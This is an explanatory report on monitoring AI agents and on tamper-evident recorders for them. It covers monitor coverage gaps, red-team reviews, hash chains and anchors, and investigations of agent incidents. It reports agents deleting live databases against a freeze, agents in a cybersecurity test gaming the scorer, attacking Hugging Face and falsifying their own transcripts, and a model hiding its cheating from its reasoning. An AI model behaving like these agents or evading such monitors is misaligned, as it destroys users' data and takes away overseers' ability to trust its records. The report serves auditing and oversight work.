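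OpenAI also reported that its monitor had flagged every problem that employees reported independently, along with others. This comparison covers only the problems that people noticed, so the monitor's miss rate could still be above zero. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times, employees report 30 obvious cases, and the monitor flags those 30 plus another 30. The monitor has then flagged every case that employees reported but missed 40% of all cases. Anthropic's testers overlooked most of the dangerous commands put in front of them, so employee reports could easily be a small and unrepresentative sample.

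Reading a random sample of unflagged runs would give a better estimate of how much a monitor misses, but it takes a lot of work when misbehavior is rare. If 1 unflagged run in 10,000 contains a serious problem, reviewers have to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding one. This helps explain why companies rely on artificial attacks. They can generate as many dangerous actions as they need this way, but those actions may not resemble what a real agent would do.

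OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers the system had by October 2026: probes that read a model's internal activity, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and hires or invites people to attack the system. Of these methods, only the audits could find ordinary misbehavior that both the monitor and the employees had missed.

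Detection also has to lead to action in time. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to a case in which OpenAI's monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for 2.5 hours before anyone ended it. That might be fast enough to limit a long attack, but not to stop an agent from sending an email. OpenAI has since added a check that can block actions. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the company requires Auto-Review for all internal use of Codex. It also reports that two incidents disclosed in October did not receive the top severity rating, the only one that immediately alerts OpenAI's security team.

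### What outside reviewers found

Even an excellent monitor misses activity that is never sent to it. For three weeks in July and August 2026, David Rein of the independent evaluator METR and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined OpenAI's monitoring. According to *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), they had access to the company's code, the monitor's instructions and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the agents' activity the system monitored.

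*Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring* (Cross, 2026) reports that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. For agents that employees ran through OpenAI's general programming interface, using models at least as strong as GPT-5.5, the estimate was only 75% to 94%, with substantial uncertainty in both directions. OpenAI's 99.9% figure from March applied to coding traffic, so it doesn't contradict these estimates, but a reader could easily have taken it to cover all of the company's agents.

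A monitor can't catch dangerous actions in traffic it doesn't read, so incomplete coverage raises the whole system's miss rate. If a monitor catches 90% of the dangerous actions it reads, and such actions are equally common in the traffic it doesn't read, it catches about 85% of them all at 94% coverage and about 68% at 75% coverage. The real figure could be lower, because unusual setups are harder to connect to a monitor and may also be where unusual behavior occurs.

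Anthropic's internal monitoring also has gaps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) separates checks that can block an action from asynchronous monitoring, which examines runs afterward. Roughly half of the text that its agents process passes through the main asynchronous monitor at some point. A second stage filters out false alarms and sends about 50 runs a week to researchers for manual review. Searches of old records can be incomplete too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts that left out a set containing a fourth incident.

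Anthropic acknowledges that its monitoring does not cover all use of its agents and can be disabled in simple ways. It describes the specific weaknesses only in the unredacted version of the risk report, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system in February and March found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has patched some of them.

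In October METR also published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which did not measure how well the monitors work. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but removed nothing, and the reviewers say the process changed none of their conclusions. The public version of the risk report leaves out the specific weaknesses in the monitoring, so other researchers cannot check how serious they are.

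## Black-box recorders: how they work and what technical tests show

The idea of a dedicated recorder for intelligent machines comes from robotics. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder to continuously log their sensor readings and internal state. They argued that investigators would need this record to find out how and why a robot caused an accident and who was responsible.

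*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the idea into a draft standard. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't affect the robot's behavior. Each entry records the time and can include sensor readings, motor commands, what a user typed, what the robot replied, and a decision with its reason. The field for decisions is optional, however, so a recorder could meet the draft standard yet hold no evidence of why the robot acted. When the storage is full, new entries overwrite the oldest, as they do in aircraft and car recorders. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), an aircraft's recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data, and a car's may keep as little as 30 seconds.

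The draft gives little protection against deliberate changes. Each entry ends with a checksum, a short number calculated from the entry's contents, which reveals accidental damage. But the checksum is non-cryptographic, so anyone who edits an entry can calculate a matching one. This weakness is more serious for a company's email agent, because an employee, an intruder or the agent itself might alter the record.

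### What an agent's recorder has to capture

Designers first have to work out which data matter, as the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* points out. For agents, *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes entries with eight fields, from the action the model proposed to that action's effects. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) stresses the importance of retries, which agent logs rarely represent. The table applies both papers' ideas to an email that gave a customer the wrong delivery date.

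| What to record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The context the agent saw, and its sources | Whether the date came from the order record or a stranger's message |
| The tool call as proposed and as run | Whether other software changed the email before it went out |
| The tool's result | Whether the mail server accepted the email |
| Each check's verdict and policy version | Which rules were in force |
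| Blocked attempts and retries | Whether the agent had rewritten a rejected email |
| Approvals | Who approved the email, when, and which draft they saw |
| Delegation | Whether another agent asked for the email, and with what authority |
| Versions of the agent and its tools | Whether somebody had recently changed the software |

Retries are easy to overlook. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's first email, the agent changes the text, and a person approves the second version. If the log contains only the agent's database query and the final email, an auditor can't tell that the first email was blocked, or whether the agent then fixed the problem or evaded the check.

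### A chain of three entries

The usual way to protect entries from later changes is a hash chain. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and nobody has a practical way to find different data that gives it too. In a chain, each hash covers both an entry and the hash before it:

*h*₁ = *H*(entry 1, 0)

*h*₂ = *H*(entry 2, *h*₁)

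*h*₃ = *H*(entry 3, *h*₂)

Suppose the company's recorder logs three events. The hashes below are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the order, which gives June 12 as the delivery date | 0000 | 4b1e |
| 2 | A manager approves a draft that gives June 12 | 4b1e | 9c07 |
| 3 | The agent sends an email that gives June 21 | 9c07 | e35a |

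After the customer complains, someone edits entry 2 so that the manager seems to have approved June 21. An auditor recomputes the hash from the altered entry and gets 51d8 instead of 9c07, which reveals the edit. Changing the stored hash to 51d8 wouldn't hide it, because entry 3 still contains 9c07.

A more careful forger would recompute the hash of entry 3 as well. The altered chain would then be consistent, so no check of the file alone would reveal the change. To detect it, the auditor needs a copy of the original final hash, e35a, from somewhere the forger can't reach.

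Deleting the end of the chain is even easier. Without entry 3, the other two entries still form a valid chain, but the record no longer shows that the agent sent anything. An auditor who has e35a, or who knows there were three entries, will notice the deletion.

An outside copy of the hash doesn't reveal an event that the recorder never captured. Suppose the agent also used a shell command to send the email to someone else, but the recorder covers only the email tool. The chain would still have the same three entries and end in the same hash, e35a, so nothing in it would show that an event is missing.

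### Signatures, timestamps and anchors

The recorder signs the final hash with a secret key, producing a digital signature that anyone with the matching public key can check. An intruder without the secret key can't rebuild the chain and sign it again, but the company can, since it holds the key. The signature also doesn't establish whose key it is. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes recording software that reports separately how well a key is tied to a known identity.

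A trusted timestamp comes from an outside authority, which signs the record's hash together with the current time. It shows that the record existed by then, though the events could have happened much earlier. Its value depends on how trustworthy the authority is, because anyone can set up a timestamp service and sign whatever time they like.

Anchoring means storing the latest hash where the operator can't change it. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes a recorder designed to work with an outside witness that periodically stores the number of entries and the latest hash. These stored values would reveal both the rebuilt chain and the missing entry 3. However, customers gain nothing if the vendor runs the witness itself.

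Recorders usually anchor entries in batches to save time and money. They hash the entries in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and continue until one hash remains, the root of a Merkle tree. To check that one entry belongs to a batch of 100, an auditor needs only seven other hashes rather than the other 99 entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain as the anchor but concede that it is often unnecessary. For an internal audit, a company can keep a hash chain in write-once storage. If the two sides have agreed on an auditor in advance, a timestamp authority or a public log may be cheaper and simpler. A blockchain is most useful when organizations in a dispute never agreed on a neutral party. That may be rare, since a company and its agent vendor can usually name an auditor in their contract.

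### Five requirements for an audit

An unaltered record can still lack what an auditor needs. Nian and colleagues define five requirements, and a system can fail any one of them while meeting the others.

| Requirement | Auditor's question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log lists a database call without its arguments or result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits a blocked first attempt |
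| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | The log doesn't show whether approval came before the email |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The log identifies the agent that sent the email but not the one that asked for it |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | An administrator can edit entries without leaving a sign |

The framework measures whether evidence exists (action coverage) separately from whether it is good enough to use (record fidelity). Suppose the email agent makes 100 tool calls and the log lists them all, but records only one of the five fields an auditor would need for each. The log has 100% action coverage but only 20% record fidelity. A vendor could truthfully advertise 100% action coverage for a log that is almost useless.

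For each rule, the record can support one of three answers: the agent complied, the agent broke the rule, or the question is undecidable. Nian and colleagues prove that the question is undecidable if even one field needed to check the rule is missing from the record of every step that could supply the needed fields.

An auditor checking the rule "no external email after reading customer data without approval" needs to know what the agent read, who received the email, and whether someone approved it first. If the recorder has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell from the log whether any email that needed approval had it, however many emails the log contains. The missing field also affects every other rule about approvals, such as one for refunds.

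The proof is short because the framework defines a rule as decidable only if the record contains every field the rule needs. Nian and colleagues say the result isn't deep. The definition is also slightly too strict, since an auditor who can see that the agent read no customer data doesn't need the approval field to decide that the email complied. But the proposition suggests that it's useful to check, before deployment, that the recorder has a field for everything the company's rules mention. This works only for rules that software can check mechanically, which excludes rules like "Do not reveal anything that could identify the customer."

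The scale for evidence integrity runs from no protection, through append-only records and hash chains, to signed records at the top. A company that signs its own log reaches the highest level, even though it could delete an entry and sign what remains. The scale would be more informative with a level for hashes that someone outside the company holds.

### Testing Aegis, and working without a log

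Nian and colleagues use Aegis, a system that members of their team built, to test whether such records are practical. Aegis intercepts each tool call and checks its contents against a set of rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person, and adds the decision to a signed hash chain.

Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and 99% of the delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. Few users would notice, since a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%).

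The short delay is good evidence that a company can check and record every tool call before it runs without slowing the agent much. The other two results are about Aegis as a guardrail, not as a recorder. They are also limited, because 48 successes out of 48 are compatible with missing up to 6% of similar attacks, and other attacks could be harder to catch. Testing the recorder would mean giving its logs to independent auditors and counting how often they reached the right verdict. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not demonstrated a complete audit, and that all of their evidence, including a scan of open-source agent projects, relies on their own tools.

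The researchers also tested how much an auditor could recover without a log. Their method subtly shifts each agent's choice of words according to a secret key. An auditor with a registry of the keys can then estimate which agent wrote each part of a finished text. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly.

In a harder test, the researchers removed everything that identified the agents, and attribution accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Other methods scored between 0% and 4.2%. The result is hard to interpret because picking one of four to six agents at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time, but the other methods' lower scores suggest that the measure was stricter than a simple choice of agent.

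Such a method might help if a report by several agents ended up in a ticketing system that had discarded their names. But someone has to install it before the run, and it can't establish whether an agent followed a rule. It also hasn't been tested against someone who tries to remove the signal.

### Three recorders from autumn 2026

Three recent designs differ in what they protect against and when the protection starts. The Agent Flight Recorder chains every event as it happens and anchors batches on a public blockchain. The open-source software NovaFabric stores each run as a folder of files and can seal the folder when the run ends. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes a general architecture in which a company chooses the important events and anchors their hashes on a blockchain.

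| | Agent Flight Recorder | NovaFabric | Brömme's black box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threat | An intruder takes over the agent's computer and rewrites its history | Someone changes the files after the run, or the agent's program tampers with the folder | Someone alters logs, forges tool records or uses a channel that nobody records |
| Protection starts | When a batch of events reaches the blockchain | After the run, if the user has turned on sealing | When a chosen event or batch reaches the blockchain |
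| Tests | Speed, cost, tampering and searches, mostly on artificial runs | Software tests and speed measurements, plus a separate evaluation of an earlier version | None |
| Replay | Not included | Five modes | Not included |

In the most informative tests, Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events in ten places and measured how often each layer of protection revealed the change.

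| Type of tampering | Hash chain alone | With batch roots | With blockchain anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Substituting another history | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, which has no later entry to reveal the change. It caught 90% because the last entry was one of the ten places tested. If changes were made at random places in the log, it would miss about 1 in 10,000.

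The last row matters more because it covers a forger who, like the careful one in the email example, builds a second, internally consistent history. Only the outside anchor exposed this forgery. These results follow from the mathematics of hashing, so the test mainly shows that the software implements the hashing correctly.

If an intruder takes over the computer, the design protects only the records that the company has already anchored. It can't guarantee that anything recorded afterwards is true. If the agent produces one event a second and each batch holds 100 events, up to 100 seconds of records are unprotected at any time. Smaller batches shorten that period but cost more. By the researchers' estimate, anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself. Batches of ten would cost about $23 on the low-cost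 network. Recording an event took a median of 48 microseconds, compared with 20 for an ordinary text log.

The researchers also planted failures in artificial logs and searched for them. When they looked for the guardrail check on one harmful action, a text search returned 79 entries, only one of which was correct. A search of the structured fields returned only the correct entry. A real investigator might gain much less from the recorder, because the researchers wrote both the failures and the searches, and they compared their recorder with a plain log instead of a mature auditing product.

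Seyedkazemi Ardebili's report on NovaFabric describes the software in detail and contains no new experiments. Its speed measurements come from the project's own benchmarks, in which full recording added about 4.6 seconds to a run of any length, plus roughly half a millisecond per intercepted call. That is a long delay for a ten-second task but negligible for an hour-long one. NovaFabric computes the hashes for its seal after the run, so the hashes can't show whether a file's contents changed during the run. The Agent Flight Recorder's continuous chain has an advantage here if the batches reach the anchor promptly.

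Brömme's paper has no performance or security tests, but it identifies two problems that any designer has to solve. First, the same event can have several digital forms (with its fields in a different order, for instance), each with a different hash, so the recorder has to convert every event to one standard form before hashing it. Second, when several agents anchor events at once, network delays and fees can change the order in which the events appear on the blockchain, so an approval might appear after the email it authorized. Brömme proposes that the company's own software number the events before anchoring them.

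### Whether replay reproduces a run

Among these designs, only NovaFabric has a replay function, which an investigator might try to use to reproduce the email agent's mistake. Three of its five replay modes don't run the agent. One displays the record, another scores the similarity of the recorded responses, and the third, called "exact", only reports whether an exact rerun might be possible.

Mocked replay, the main mode that does run something, restarts the agent's program and feeds it the recorded answers from the model and some of the tools. In the example, the program would receive the model's old answer, "June 21", and write the same email. By default, the replay stops with an error if the program makes a model call that has no recorded answer in the folder.

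Mocked replay can therefore test whether the software around the model still behaves the same way. It can't show why the model wrote "June 21" or whether it would do so again, because the model never runs. Seyedkazemi Ardebili explicitly does not claim that NovaFabric can replay remote model calls exactly, since providers change their models over time.

The fifth mode, which is experimental, lets an investigator change one recorded event before the replay. If the investigator changes the model's answer, the program receives the new answer. If the investigator changes a tool's result, only the saved output changes, so this mode can't show how the program would have responded to a different delivery date in the database.

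Replay can also have real effects. By default, NovaFabric refuses tool calls that it recognizes as having outside effects, but it reports other network connections without blocking them. Someone who carelessly replayed the email agent could send the customer a second wrong email.

### Completeness and truth

Hashes, signatures and anchors protect a record's integrity, but checking whether the record is complete requires a source outside the recorder. If the recorder lists 1,000 sent emails and the mail server lists 1,003, three are missing from the record. Brömme notes that a monitor can look for missing events only where an independent source defines which events to expect. The mail server is such a source for emails, but the company may have none for the files the agent read.

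Where the recorder sits also affects how complete the record is. A system like Aegis sits between the agent and its tools, so a company could configure it to refuse any call it can't record. By default, NovaFabric lets the agent carry on if the recorder fails, and notes the gap where it can. Under the robot standard, data flows only one way, so the recorder can't stop the robot from acting unrecorded. A company might accept gaps for an agent that only looks up delivery dates, but not for one that issues refunds.

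Bindschaedler and colleagues state that they do not guarantee a complete record. As future work, they suggest running the gateway to the agent's tools in a hardware-isolated environment, much as Jin and colleagues did with a guardrail. Even then, the record would be complete only if the agent had no other route to its tools.

A complete and unaltered record can also be false. If the courier entered the wrong date in the database, the recorder will preserve it. If the agent writes "the manager approved this" and the recorder copies that text into the approval field, the hash chain will protect a false statement. To prevent this, Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that each approval carry a cryptographic signature that ties the approver to the specific action. They also record each tool's output separately from the agent's interpretation of it.

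Brömme warns of a worse problem, in which compromised software could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute. The substitute would then have a valid hash, a valid timestamp and a permanent place on the blockchain. Signing each event at its source would make this harder. For example, the mail server could sign its own confirmation.

### Logged reasoning as evidence

A record of what an agent did doesn't necessarily show why it did it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* distinguishes information that influenced an action from information that supports it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can lead the agent to write an email without justifying anything in it. A recorder can show that the agent read the note before it wrote the email, but the order of events alone doesn't establish that the note was the cause.

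*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) argues that if a robot with explicit ethical rules logged the internal states of its ethical reasoning, an investigator could discover exactly why it made a wrong decision. The closest equivalent for many language models is the reasoning they write before they act. But this reasoning is also text the model generates, and it may leave out what led to the action.

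Training can make such omissions more likely. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, studied an OpenAI model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks and wrote in its reasoning that it would. When they penalized such statements during training, the model learned to hide its intention but continued to cheat. An investigator who relied on the reasoning to find cheating would have missed those cases.

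A perfect recorder would have preserved the reasoning equally well with or without the penalty. The difference came from the model's training, which a company that rents the model can't observe. If the email agent's reasoning mentions that it guessed the date, that is useful evidence, but the agent may also have guessed without mentioning it.

Designers disagree about whether to record the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models and versions, can raise privacy and intellectual property concerns, and may be covered by a provider's contract that forbids customers to log it. NovaFabric stores the model's full responses. Where the contract allows it, keeping the reasoning seems better for investigations, since even an incomplete account can contain an admission. Investigators should treat it as a lead to check against the tool calls.

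Investigators can also test an explanation by experiment. If they suspect that a stranger's message led to the wrong date, they can run the agent many times with the message and many times without it. A good record makes this possible by preserving everything else the agent saw, but investigators also need access to the same version of the model. The experiment measures how much the message changes the frequency of the mistake, which may not settle what happened in one particular run.

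### Privacy and retention

A recorder may have to keep customers' names, addresses and messages to show what the email agent did. NovaFabric stores full prompts and model responses at every recording level, including the one called "minimal". Before it finalizes the folder, it scans the contents with 18 rules for API keys and access tokens and redacts what it finds. It masks personal data only if the user turns on a separate option. A company that installed the software only to check tool calls could end up with a second, searchable copy of its customer correspondence.

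According to Zorz, Halo-record never stores raw arguments, only a hash and a redacted summary. This reduces the damage if the log leaks, but an investigator can't read the original email unless the company kept it elsewhere. Hashing also doesn't always hide short, predictable values. Unless the recorder mixes in a secret, someone who suspects a hash stands for a particular phone number can hash that number and compare the two.

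The Agent Flight Recorder can encrypt the contents of each event with a separate key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can then receive three keys and read only those events. But the software derives these keys from a single key for the whole batch, so anyone who obtains the batch key can read every event in the batch.

This also complicates deletion. If a customer asks the company to erase an email, deleting that event's key isn't enough, because the software can derive it again. The company has to destroy or replace the batch key, and destroying it would make the other events in the batch unreadable too. The hash stays on the blockchain either way. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, whether this counts as erasure under European data protection law depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining metadata reveals.

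The opposite risk is deleting evidence too early. If a recorder overwrites its oldest entries after a day, the record of an email would be gone by the time a customer complained about it three weeks later. If only the hash survives, it proves that a record existed, but the company can't restore the contents from it. NovaFabric lets a company place a legal hold on its records to prevent deletion, but a hold covers a whole registry of runs. One dispute could therefore stop the company from erasing the personal data of uninvolved customers.

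Brömme recommends recording according to risk, anchoring events such as approvals, data transfers and changes of privilege individually and routine messages in periodic batches. This saves money and exposes less data, but someone has to decide in advance what is routine. The proposition about missing fields also applies to redaction. If the company redacts every recipient's address, an auditor can no longer check whether the emails went to the address on the order. The recorder could instead store a keyed hash of each address, which would let the auditor check whether the two match without seeing either one.

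## Incident investigations, surveys of practice and legal duties

When researchers test a recorder, they know what happened and can check the log against it. After a real incident, an investigator has only whatever records exist, and a company with a stake in the outcome often holds them. Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 show how much investigators can establish from such records.

### Two deleted databases

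In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, whose product builds software from plain-language instructions. The project was under a "code and action freeze", meaning that nothing in the live system was supposed to change. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The public record consisted mainly of Lemkin's posts about his chat with the agent. In the chat, the agent wrote that it had run unauthorized commands, panicked when database queries returned nothing, and ignored an instruction to wait for human approval. It also wrote that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of a project, would not work. That was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data.

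The agent's admissions and its false statement about the rollback came from the same conversation, and readers can't tell from the text which parts to believe. Lemkin later told Fortune that the agent's report that it had deleted the database was wrong, and that he should have challenged it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database, so Lemkin may have meant only that the data was recoverable.

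That confirmation and the recovery showed what happened to the data, but not why the agent deleted it. "Panic" was the agent's description, and no published record supports or contradicts it. It is also unclear whether any software enforced the freeze. Masad's response suggests that none did, because he said Replit was working on a planning-only mode that would keep the agent away from live code.

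Replit ran the platform, so it was in the best position to answer these questions. According to the broadcaster NDTV, Masad promised a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened". But a user who restores the data with the rollback feature could lose part of the evidence about how it disappeared, unless a separate recorder keeps a copy. According to a description quoted in The Stack, a technology news site, the feature reverses database changes and the AI's conversation context along with edits to the code.

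The second deletion left better evidence, because the agent's command went through another company's server. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates it to April 24, 2026. The victim was PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Crane wrote that the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a problem with a credential. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the database; the deletion took nine seconds.

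Railway gave its own account in an article by Mahmoud Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both sides published the same command and agreed that Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. They disagreed about two other things.

| Question | PocketOS's founder | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Could the token have had narrower permissions? | No, every token had full authority | Yes, a token could cover a single project or environment, but this one covered the whole account |
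| Did recent backups survive? | No, the latest recoverable one was three months old | Yes, off-site backups survived, though the dashboard made backups look unavailable |

Railway held the evidence on both the backups and the tokens. More than 30 hours after the deletion, it still hadn't told Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway later recovered the database, which settled the question about backups. The dispute about tokens is narrower than it looks, because Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make the right choice obvious. A saved copy of the page Crane used would probably resolve the rest.

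Crane also asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, and that it had violated every principle it was given. Crane treats this reply as a written confession. The reply is weak evidence of the cause, because the agent wrote it afterward in answer to a question that invited an apology.

In its reply, the agent may have admitted to a violation it didn't commit. One rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code. Deleting a database volume isn't a git command, so an auditor who applied the rule literally would find no violation. The agent more plausibly broke another rule it quoted, which forbids guessing.

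The trace from before the deletion would be much better evidence, because it could show what the agent had read about the token and the volume and whether it had considered asking for help. Neither Crane's post nor Abdelwahab's article includes that trace. Cursor and Anthropic may have held parts of it, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* noted that neither had made a statement comparable to Railway's.

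Railway could identify the most dangerous weakness from the record of one command and fix it without knowing the agent's reasons. Its dashboard already let users undo a deletion for 48 hours, and the company extended this to commands sent by software. Deciding whether Cursor, Anthropic, Railway or PocketOS should bear most of the responsibility would take much more evidence.

### The message-board investigation

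In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the online repository of AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what they did. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16.

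Some tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to trick the automated scorer. The records suggest that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They also wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts, so many researched ways to falsify, edit or delete their own records.

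The investigators could date the main events. The first message on the main board appeared on the evening of July 8, the attack began on July 11, and many of the runs ended on July 12. OpenAI copied the board on July 20 and agreed to the outside investigation on July 29.

The investigators' understanding depended heavily on which transcripts they had. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, it added 1,196 more, including every transcript that mentioned the board. The investigators had assumed that one recurring term meant a project phase. During the third visit, they learned that it was usually the name of an agent that had assigned work to many of the others. When that agent was active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board.

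| Record | Contents | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of the main message board | About 63,000 messages and 6,000 files | Some agents also communicated elsewhere, and edits or deletions were possible |
| About 1,300 transcripts | Agents' actions and written reasoning | Most lacked some activity, none had times for individual actions, and about 7% contained falsified tool calls |

To estimate how complete the transcripts were, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but the transcripts captured only a little over 90% of it because parts were missing. This is the same kind of check as comparing an email agent's log with the mail server's, and it worked because two separate records covered the same events.

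The investigators found it harder to establish whether the records were true. The falsified tool calls they found were all small experiments and easy to spot, but a more ambitious falsification might leave no visible sign. According to OpenAI, agents had also gained administrator access to the computers running the board by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied it. METR considers it unlikely that agents changed the board's contents in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

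Brömme cites this incident as a reason to keep evidence outside the environment agents can influence. If OpenAI had stored hashes of the messages elsewhere as they arrived, the investigators could have checked whether anyone had altered them. Hashes would not have exposed the falsified tool calls, which were false from the start. To detect those, the investigators would have needed a separate record from the system that carried out each command.

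OpenAI said it could not recover the timestamp of every action within the available time and computing budget, so the investigators estimated the missing times and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved. A recorder that timestamped each entry as it arrived would have made the estimates unnecessary.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so people could read only a small part of the evidence. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol was also one of the models involved in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and one of its summaries did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious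 and deceptive.

METR found no case in which Sol lied, but was not confident it would have noticed one. The counts of agents and messages are therefore easier to trust than the descriptions of what the agents were thinking, which depended more on Sol's choice of excerpts. In an investigation of this size, having a reliable model to read the log matters almost as much as having a reliable log.

### How far the aviation comparison holds

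A flight recorder is useful partly because its hardware can survive a crash, regulations specify what it must record, and an independent investigator has a legal right to the data. In the United States, for example, regulations require newer airliners to record 88 kinds of measurement, and the National Transportation Safety Board can demand the recording without the airline's consent.

The closest equivalent to crash-protected hardware is storage that the agent cannot reach. The designs in the previous section show that this is technically possible, but the published accounts of these three incidents do not mention a recorder with such storage. At OpenAI, some activity disappeared from the transcripts when the agents' isolated workspaces restarted. Protection against deliberate changes also matters more for agents than for aircraft, because an aircraft cannot rewrite its own flight data.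 Agents in the ExploitGym test worked out how to falsify entries in their transcripts.

Regulations list what airliners must record, but no regulation yet does the same for AI agents in general. Investigators can compare one flight with another when every recorder stores the same measurements. An investigator comparing the Replit and PocketOS deletions, however, would have a chat about one and a server command from the other.

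The third arrangement existed only in voluntary form. METR took no payment for its investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI supplied more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the investigators back to examine more data. This cooperation allowed METR to publish within seven weeks of the first message on the board, whereas aviation investigations often take a year or more.

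But the investigators had access only because OpenAI granted it. They and the company agreed on seven questions to investigate, which did not cover how the behavior had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective. An accident investigator trying to prevent a repeat would need answers to both. OpenAI retrieved the data for METR's investigators, could redact any non-public information, and allowed them to publish only thirty excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning. METR reports that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

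The investigators also could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a sensible security measure, but it prevented them from repeating the run with one condition changed. Aviation investigators can usually examine another aircraft of the same type, whereas the model involved in an agent incident may exist only at the company under investigation.

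METR also acknowledges that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

### Surveys of tools and code

These three incidents became public because something went badly wrong, so they can't show what records companies usually keep. Surveys could show this, but the evidence is indirect. Nian and colleagues report scanning six open-source agent projects (OpenHands, SWE-agent, Generative Agents, Gorilla, MLAgentBench and CodeAct) with Agent Audit, an automated scanner that reads source code without running it and looks for patterns that often cause security problems. The scan produced 617 findings, of which 269 (44%) were classed as critical. About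 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

None of these findings directly measures whether anyone could audit the agents. Nian and colleagues argue that auditing requires security, since an attacker who takes control of a tool can also corrupt the record of what it did. That concern is reasonable, but security and auditability are only loosely connected. A project that leaves inputs unchecked could still log them perfectly, allowing an auditor to reconstruct an attack from start to finish, while a project that fixes every security problem could keep no log at all.

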